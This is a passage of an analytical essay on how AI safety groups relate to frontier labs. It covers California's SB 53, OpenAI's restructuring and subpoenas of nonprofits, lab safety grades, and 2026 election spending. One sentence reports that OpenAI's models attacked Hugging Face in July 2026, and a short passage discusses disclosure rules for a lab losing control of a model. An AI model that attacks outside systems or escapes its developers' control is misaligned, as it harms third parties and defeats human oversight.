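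The sponsors also responded to the complaint that the law only copies existing practice by saying that existing practice was slipping. "Are they starting to skimp in some areas at some companies? Yes," said Billen of Encode in an interview republished by AI News (2025). He pointed to OpenAI's statement that it might "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. He argued that a law would hold companies to their promises.

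He was only partly right. A large developer that breaks its own framework now risks a penalty, where before it risked mainly embarrassment. But it can lawfully weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days, so OpenAI could keep its "adjust" clause. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed the charge, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

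The second reading seems right about the groups' motives, and the first fairly describes most of what they got. Neither gives much support to the agency claim, but the first gives some support to Yew and Judge's worry, because a weak law can hold off a stronger one just as a voluntary promise can.

### Sacks's accusation

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks replied on X to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. He accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

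Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had backed SB 53 only because Congress was slow. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine.

Amodei (2025) replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed to the $500 million exemption and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of it. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us". That argument applies to start-ups that build products on Claude, but not to those that train competitors to it. The exemption is a much better answer because it protects both kinds of start-up.

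SB 53 could not have damaged any start-up by October 2025, because it took effect in January 2026. It is hard to see how it would do so now. A company that builds on someone else's model has no duties under the law, because the definition of a frontier developer counts only the computing that the company itself used. A company that trains its own model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (roughly $100 million of computing in 2023) also has no duties.

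A company that trains a larger model but earns less than $500 million must publish a short report with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, most of which it would put in its documentation anyway. It must also report serious incidents, and it must not make misleading claims about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers. Amodei was therefore slightly wrong to say that the law exempts every company below the revenue threshold. The law's $1 million penalties do not apply to such a company, although an employee could sue it for retaliation.

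The law does not require anything an open-weight developer cannot do, such as recalling a model or monitoring everyone who downloads it. Sacks may have had other state laws in mind, but many of those, like Colorado's, address discrimination rather than catastrophe.

Critics can reasonably worry that a later version of SB 53 will cover smaller companies. The legislature wrote that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, but lowering the revenue threshold would take a new law.

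### A "DMV for AI"

The argument resumed in August 2026. On a podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture, and Amodei answered both men in a long post on X.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited SB 53 and federal testing that would be more rigorous for frontier models than for others. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to the computing it needs, not to regulation.

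He also said that SB 1047 had a lower threshold than SB 53, "but we objected to that". Anthropic's July 2024 letter gives this claim little support. In it, Anthropic asked that an agency be able to raise the threshold later, but its proposed replacement started at the same $100 million in training costs. The following month, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill largely exempted smaller players.

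Sacks replied that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for long queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for testing and approval while China, without such rules, pulled ahead. He made a similar argument on the podcast against an agency modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) says both Amodei and Altman support such an agency.

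This objection is wrong about SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because neither makes a developer wait for anyone's approval. But it is a serious objection to the compulsory pre-release testing that Amodei had called for in July. Quartz (2026) reported that his proposal would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. A start-up that caught up with today's frontier would still have to wait for testing, unless the government kept raising the threshold.

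Kahn, who sided with Amodei, pointed out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. This shows that regulation doesn't always lead to monopoly, but it is weaker evidence about a market where a new competitor may need billions of dollars and can lose its lead through a few months' delay.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

Within a week of Amodei's post, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. Its models had attacked Hugging Face in July without triggering any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under SB 53, companies must report losing control of a model only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. In 2025, legislators had narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm, again to satisfy the bill's opponents.

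OpenAI wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. It said its new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quoted Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warning that such costs could become a "moat" against newer firms, though he added that the protections might still be necessary.

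The laws would protect large AI companies from smaller competitors only if legislators extended the new duties to those competitors. With the $500 million threshold in place, the cost would fall on OpenAI and its largest rivals. OpenAI could still gain, since it had already paid for safeguards that some of those rivals might not have.

In September OpenAI backed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, the Washington Examiner reported in *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Safety groups had wanted outside audits in SB 1047 and SB 53 when OpenAI was lobbying against both bills.

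## Safety groups against OpenAI's restructuring, and public grading of labs

While OpenAI was trying to change SB 53 in 2025, it was also fighting Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, over who would control OpenAI. Encode and other nonprofits wanted state officials or a court to stop the company from freeing its business from its nonprofit parent. Other safety groups publish grades for the labs, and in November 2026 the heads of several groups signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Such conduct is stronger evidence against the claim that safety groups act for the labs than the bills are, since the bills usually ended in a compromise that both sides could accept.

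### The fight over OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would receive shares but lose control of the business.

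Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and ran its competitor xAI, was already suing to stop the restructuring. Encode asked the court for permission to file an amicus brief (a submission from someone who is not a party to the case) supporting Musk's request for an injunction. OpenAI had promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Encode doubted that a company answering to ordinary shareholders would keep that promise. In March 2025 the judge refused the injunction but let the case continue.

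In April, former OpenAI employees, academics and campaigners published an open letter called "Not For Private Gain". They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, to block the plan because it would remove the safeguards that made OpenAI answer to the public. Geoffrey Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the letter. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and said it had decided this after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

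The campaign continued because formal control might mean little in practice. In June the Midas Project, an AI company watchdog, published "The OpenAI Files" with another group. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes it as a 50-page report on how a little-known nonprofit became a money-making household name. The Midas Project, whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston, also organised an open letter asking OpenAI to be more transparent about the restructuring. More than 10,000 people signed it.

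OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation and the right to appoint its directors. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety and security, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model. The groups failed to stop the restructuring, but OpenAI had dropped the part they objected to most. It is hard to say how much the groups contributed to that change, since the attorneys general had their own duty to protect the charity's assets.

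The bootleggers in this case were OpenAI's competitors. Meta had asked California's attorney general to block the conversion, and Musk made a takeover bid for OpenAI in February 2025. An injunction would have helped both. Encode's campaign therefore fits Yandle's pattern, but it is not evidence that safety groups serve the frontier labs as a class.

### The subpoenas

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served two subpoenas from OpenAI at the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, one addressed to Encode and one to Calvin himself (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Johnston received a subpoena later that month. Particle News reported that at least seven nonprofits eventually said OpenAI had subpoenaed them. Six had no part in Musk's lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a brief.

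OpenAI used subpoenas to try to find out who was behind its critics. It asked Encode for documents on any role Musk had in founding the group, and for its communications with Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk had reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into his bid to take over OpenAI. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces Calvin's account, including his answer that no such documents existed. Other subpoenas asked for donor information. Johnston said OpenAI also wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor that the Midas Project had spoken to.

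Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had made itself part of the case by siding with Musk. According to The Decoder, he said the company was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that using a sheriff to serve papers is standard procedure. Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on harmonising the bill with other standards. The Midas Project, Encode and the San Francisco Foundation all denied that Musk funded them. Some groups said the subpoenas had led insurers to refuse to insure them. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic.

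OpenAI's suspicion had some basis. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has advised xAI. A company being sued by a competitor may reasonably ask whether that competitor is also funding a campaign against it. But OpenAI didn't need a list of the congressional offices a one-man watchdog had visited to find out about Musk's money. Whatever OpenAI intended, it was treating these groups as opponents, and a small nonprofit can hardly afford the lawyers to answer such demands.

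The dispute with Musk continued after the restructuring. In April 2026 Kwon asked the two attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The verdict concerned Musk's claims, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had been right about the nonprofits.

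Safety groups have kept going to court. In autumn 2026 the Future of Life Institute told its newsletter subscribers that it had filed an amicus brief in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI.

### Report cards for the labs

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies since 2024. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities, whistleblower policies and military contracts. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public sources, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

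| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | No |
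| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F | No |

"Existential safety" means readiness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Even the top-ranked companies got a D+ for it, and panellists called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

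The clearest sign of how companies react to the index is whether they answer its survey. Five did, while xAI failed to respond for the first time. Responding takes little effort and helps a company's grade, because it is one of the indicators.

Another nonprofit, SaferAI, rates only the companies' published safety frameworks, looking at how each company identifies risks, sets measurable limits, reduces the risks and assigns responsibility. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and no company did better than "weak". The Future of Life Institute's grades are not fully independent of these ratings, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade frameworks, though its own panel does the scoring.

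Critics can object that such grades reward companies with large safety teams. Several of the index's indicators do require staff, such as running controlled trials of whether a model helps people cause harm, publishing safety research and supporting outside researchers. The institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety, so a small company that is careful but publishes little will score badly. Another indicator is whether a developer prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Open-weight developers cannot reliably do this, so the index favours closed models, as do some of the laws the groups have proposed.

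However, wealth alone doesn't earn a company a good grade. Meta and xAI could afford any safety team they wanted, and Google is far richer than Anthropic but scored lower. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in December on a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, and open-weight models did worst there too. So they don't look worse only because their makers do less paperwork.

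The index also has a possible conflict of interest that would worry a lab more than a start-up. One of the seven panellists who graded the companies is Sneha Revanur, the founder and president of Encode, which had fought OpenAI in court. The institute says it chose panellists without conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades secret, so outsiders can't check whether the dispute affected the grading.

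### A call to ban superintelligence

The index's indicators also include whether a company has endorsed a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It is odd that the institute grades companies on support for its own campaign, but a front for the industry would be unlikely to ask companies to endorse this ban, since several of them say they want to build superintelligence.

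Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did at least one current OpenAI researcher, Leo Gao. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not, though all three had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, which contained no specific demands. This difference supports one part of the critics' case, that lab leaders are happy to warn of catastrophe as long as the warning doesn't commit them to anything. But it also counts against the idea that safety groups ask only for what the labs will accept.

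Only some safety groups wanted a ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute already favoured an international halt, while the sponsors of SB 53 were campaigning for disclosure rules. People at the labs have moved some way towards restraint. By July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for an option to slow down, and Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would support a slowdown or pause if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, did the same in a way everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that no company had offered to go first.

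### Whether the groups spare Anthropic

If safety groups went easy on any company, it would probably be Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded it out of concern about safety, it shares the groups' vocabulary, and it hires from the same circles. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of such commitments who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change. Others in the safety community sharply criticized his defense, and the July index recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

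AI-ethics critics were less surprised. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thought the policy had been flawed from the start because it focused mostly on future catastrophes instead of ordinary errors and misuse.

The harshest criticism came in November, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The last charge resembles one David Sacks had made a year earlier. The signatories included Hendrycks, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research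 Institute, Johnston and the leaders of PauseAI. All three camps of critics were also represented, by the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Émile Torres.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the Center's supporting charges, including the February revision and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, adds Anthropic's bargaining over SB 1047 and its draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was more measured about the draft, finding it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. But he was not sure it was better than no law, given how many state laws it would override. Calvin of Encode also took part in the argument over the draft, and Amodei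 replied to him.

The statement's site lists about 90 names, though more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. None of the 90 is from METR, Redwood Research, RAND or the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their absence might suggest dependence on AI companies, since METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to do its work. But an evaluator also has a good reason to stay out of a campaign against a company it evaluates, and METR has criticised Anthropic's safety reporting in its own reviews.

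### Labs as ordinary companies

Some safety advocates had been saying since 2024 that nobody should have relied on Anthropic's promises in the first place. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Staying at the frontier costs billions of dollars, which only large technology companies and big investors can provide.
2. Those backers won't pay for a model that the developer might withhold for altruistic reasons.
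3. So even a lab founded for safety has to behave like any other company seeking profit, or lose its place at the frontier.
4. Its safety policy will last only until it becomes expensive, and a law based on that policy starts from an outline the companies wrote.

They conclude that safety advocates should regard a lab's policy staff as corporate lobbyists and stop treating a job on such a team as a way to advance AI safety. They make an exception for technical safety research, where they think the companies' interests mostly align with the public's. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, raised similar suspicions about Anthropic's governance. It called the Long-Term Benefit Trust weak and criticised the company for severance agreements that barred former staff from disparaging it.

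The February revision is what we would expect if this argument is right. The argument does not explain everything Anthropic has done, since Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its models, including for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Still, it is a more useful warning to safety groups than most of what their opponents say, because it shows how a group could end up serving a lab by trusting it, even without taking its money. It also suggests that the groups should be more careful about laws like SB 53 that rely on companies' own policies.

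### Who gains when a group attacks one lab

Critics can reply that an attack on one lab may help another. Hendrycks's past work for xAI makes the question fair, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin is among the first signatories of the statement against Anthropic. Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" in the race for self-improving AI, four months after his institute's panel ranked it first for safety. If customers or investors had left Anthropic because of the statement, they might well have gone to a company with a worse grade.

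The two judgements are compatible, because a company can have better safety practices than its rivals and still be leading a race that nobody should be running. Mowshowitz likewise says that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic defended its record to a departing researcher by saying that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". On the index's evidence that is probably true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that nobody should be running the race.

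The groups' demands are better evidence of whom they serve than which company they criticize at a given time. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wanted Anthropic to stop its work on self-improving AI and to push for a law that would make competitors such as OpenAI and xAI stop too. Encode's brief was more open to the accusation that safety groups serve AI companies, because an injunction would have restrained only OpenAI.

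There is also no sign yet that the statement moved business to Anthropic's rivals. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day in the largest public offering ever, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion.

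## Election spending and the fight over federal pre-emption

In 2026, the heads of several safety groups called Anthropic unsafe. That year, the company gave a reported $40 million to a political organisation co-founded by the head of another safety group. OpenAI's president and his wife gave $25 million to the opposing side. The two sides backed rival candidates for Congress, and much of their disagreement was about pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject.

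Safety groups care about pre-emption because they have won nearly all their binding American rules in the states. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them, frontier labs would be free of almost every safety duty they now have under American law.

### From a moratorium to a bargain

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. By November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass it, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). When that failed too, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An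 executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the plan depended on judges and on how much states feared losing funding. Governor Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

In 2026 the debate shifted to what defenders of state regulation would get in exchange for pre-emption. In June Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the two representatives behind the FRONTIER Act, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators were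 working on a stricter draft that would override state laws but also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Congress had not passed a pre-emption law by early December. On 2 December a Utah legislator, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating the idea at an event (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Democrats won both houses in November, but Trump keeps his veto, so a pre-emption law now needs support from both parties.

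The labs disagreed about the moratorium, though less about pre-emption in general. Google asked the White House in March 2025 to support overriding state laws on frontier models, and lobbyists for Google and Meta reportedly urged the Senate to pass the ten-year ban. OpenAI sought relief from state laws in 2025, and it still wanted a national law when it backed several California bills in September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued publicly against the moratorium, but he too wanted a federal standard, and the bill Anthropic drafted in 2026 would override many state laws. Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Washington think tank and advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the moratorium. Safety groups have generally been much less willing than Anthropic to give up state laws.

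Accelerationists argue that a patchwork of state rules hurts start-ups most. This is plausible for laws on how companies use AI, such as Colorado's law on discrimination, because a small firm may have customers in many states. But it is a poor argument for overriding SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which put almost no duties on companies with revenue below $500 million. The June draft was aimed at laws on developing models, and would mainly have freed OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic from such laws.

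### The money on each side

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give the money to candidates. It wants light regulation and one national rule. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites Federal Election Commission filings showing that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The network started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, but its support then shrank. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. An aide to Ron Conway, an investor who had lobbied against SB 1047, said Conway regretted giving to the network.

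According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, a second pro-industry group, Innovation Council Action, planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans with the blessing of David Sacks. But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) put the whole pro-industry side's reported election spending at only $27.9 million as of 6 November. Most of the planned $100 million therefore either went unspent or paid for things that groups don't have to report as election spending.

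Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. The group wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave the group's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, a reported $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. The restriction matters less than it seems, because a donor who pays for a group's lobbying and issue advertising frees other donors' money for campaigns.

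Carson was already president of Americans for Responsible Innovation when he helped to found Public First. This is the most direct link between a lab's money and a safety group, because one person was leading both a think tank that takes positions on AI law and a political group that relied heavily on Anthropic's money. It doesn't show that any of that money reached the think tank, which was fighting the moratorium months before Public First existed. But anyone who raises $40 million from a company has a reason to be careful about criticising it, whether or not he acts on it.

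| Network | Main known donors | What it wants | Reported or planned spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, $25 million each | Light regulation under one national rule | $28.4 million by mid-October |
| Innovation Council Action | Not disclosed | The election of Republicans who favour the industry | Over $100 million planned |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million (not for elections); Amodei, $1 million | Stronger safeguards | About $15 million on one New York primary |
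| Guardrails Alliance | Not a single dominant donor on record; $1.65 million in new gifts in October | Stronger AI rules | $1.2 million against candidates backed by Leading the Future |
| Tomorrow Together | Unclear | Rules for AI and data centres | $4 million announced |

Gage counts $44.4 million from safety and populist groups that support regulation, about 60% more than the industry side spent. The populists worry more about jobs, electricity bills and data centres than about catastrophe, so the total overstates what safety groups alone could raise. The lead is still unusual for a movement that describes itself as facing an army of industry lobbyists.

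### Bores against Lasher

Leading the Future first attacked Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that he was far from the lead at the time. Leading the Future's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told Weigel that Bores was serving the effective altruism movement. Bores replied that his opponents were "searching for a boogeyman".

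Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him and that Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge analyzed federal filings and put the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which would mean Public First spent closer to $13 million. On either figure, Public First, which Anthropic backed, outspent Leading the Future, which Brockman backed. Total outside spending passed $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

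Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. That was a strange victory for Leading the Future, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. But the network may still have deterred other politicians, as did Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC it was copying, which punished a few politicians to warn the rest. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring an $8 million campaign against her, even if the candidate who beats her supports the bill too.

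Anthropic's side of the race is harder to interpret. With the company's support, Public First backed the candidate who wrote the RAISE Act, a law that regulates Anthropic. That looks like evidence against self-interest, but by June the act closely resembled SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, and a friendly member of Congress might benefit the company far more than the law hurt it.

Public First also gave at least $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress. Anthropic had asked for much of his bill, SB 1047, to be removed, so he was not simply acting for the company as a state legislator. Safety groups had supported both him and Bores before Public First existed, so these two candidates are poor evidence that Anthropic's money changed the groups' choice of allies.

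Some people on the left still objected, including Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders. He accused traditional safety advocates of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people who want to pause it. Transformer reports that safety advocates also ended up opposing progressives in primaries in North Carolina and California.

### What the money bought in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. The most they spent on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the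 midterms "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

Public First also had mixed results. In Florida's 25th district, it spent $857,426 on the Republican Scott Singer, who lost to the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz. Leading the Future spent $259,574 on Moskowitz. In Alabama, Public First had spent $960,000 to support a Republican in the primary, who then lost in November. In Colorado's 8th district, it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists his defeat as a win for the Anthropic-backed side.

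Win rates are a bad measure of influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how crypto committees raise their win rates by giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats. One of its beneficiaries, Representative Nathaniel Moran, had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, so the network did not consistently reward opponents of regulation.

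The safety and populist side has a more impressive statistic, since all eleven candidates targeted by Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance lost. It needs the same scepticism, because Democrats were winning seats across the country, as Franzen describes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026), and a committee that attacks Republicans in such a year will usually look effective. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who both work for the Center for AI Safety, which had good reason to claim more, point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026) that more voters cited other issues, including corruption and the cost of living.

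The elections weakened the threat behind the strategy of Leading the Future. The group finished with just over $20 million, and Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The backlash of September 2026

The accusation against safety groups became a campaign message that autumn. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned in a series of posts warning about AI. The posts had 173 million views by the end of the month. Amodei then published an essay calling for companies to pace frontier development, and Altman and Elon Musk supported finding ways to do this. Trump responded by calling the alarm about AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that only China was happy about.

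Some of the attacks that followed were about money and some about politics. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety researchers to the people who fought disinformation on social media, whom it regards as censors. It objected to the evaluator METR partly because METR's chief executive had argued for open borders. Somebody's views on immigration have no bearing on whether an AI model is dangerous or whether an evaluator is independent of a lab. The paper also predicts that safety groups will oversee the industry, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they serve it.

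In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, written for the Midas Project's publication Model Republic, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was spreading these attacks. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, and counted how often each appeared per day. All nine rose sharply after Coxon resigned.

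Johnston concludes that much of the backlash came from an overlapping network of people and organisations tied to the AI industry or the White House. The network included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and the podcast Sacks co-hosted. He also found prominent critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left who regard safety fears as industry hype.

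The analysis is good evidence that these organisations took part in the backlash, but much weaker evidence that they organised it. Johnston chose accounts because they were pushing the narrative, so his sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. Millions of people saw the resignation, so we would also expect a sudden rise in posts without any coordination. Comparing these accounts with those that praised Coxon would have helped, because the latter probably also included many people with jobs or grants in the field.

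Johnston is a party to the dispute. OpenAI had subpoenaed him and the Midas Project, which he runs, and OpenAI's president is one of the largest donors to a group Johnston names. He acknowledges that well-funded organisations also promote warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism. But he is not an obvious ally of Anthropic, since he signed the statement against it two months later.

Model Republic's later investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, provides stronger evidence of payment. It identified over 80 influencers who had probably received money to promote articles favourable to the industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". For most of them, Model Republic inferred payment from patterns in the posts. Most of the posts carried no disclosure, but one carried a disclosure naming Build American AI, a nonprofit connected to Brockman,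 Andreessen and Horowitz. Other campaigns had links to Innovation Council Action.

One version of the September narrative was that safety groups were helping OpenAI and Anthropic entrench their power. If Johnston is right about Leading the Future's part in the backlash, OpenAI's president was helping to fund an organisation that promoted attacks on people accused of serving his company. The attacks have not persuaded most voters that the danger is invented. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60% of voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

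### One lab's allies

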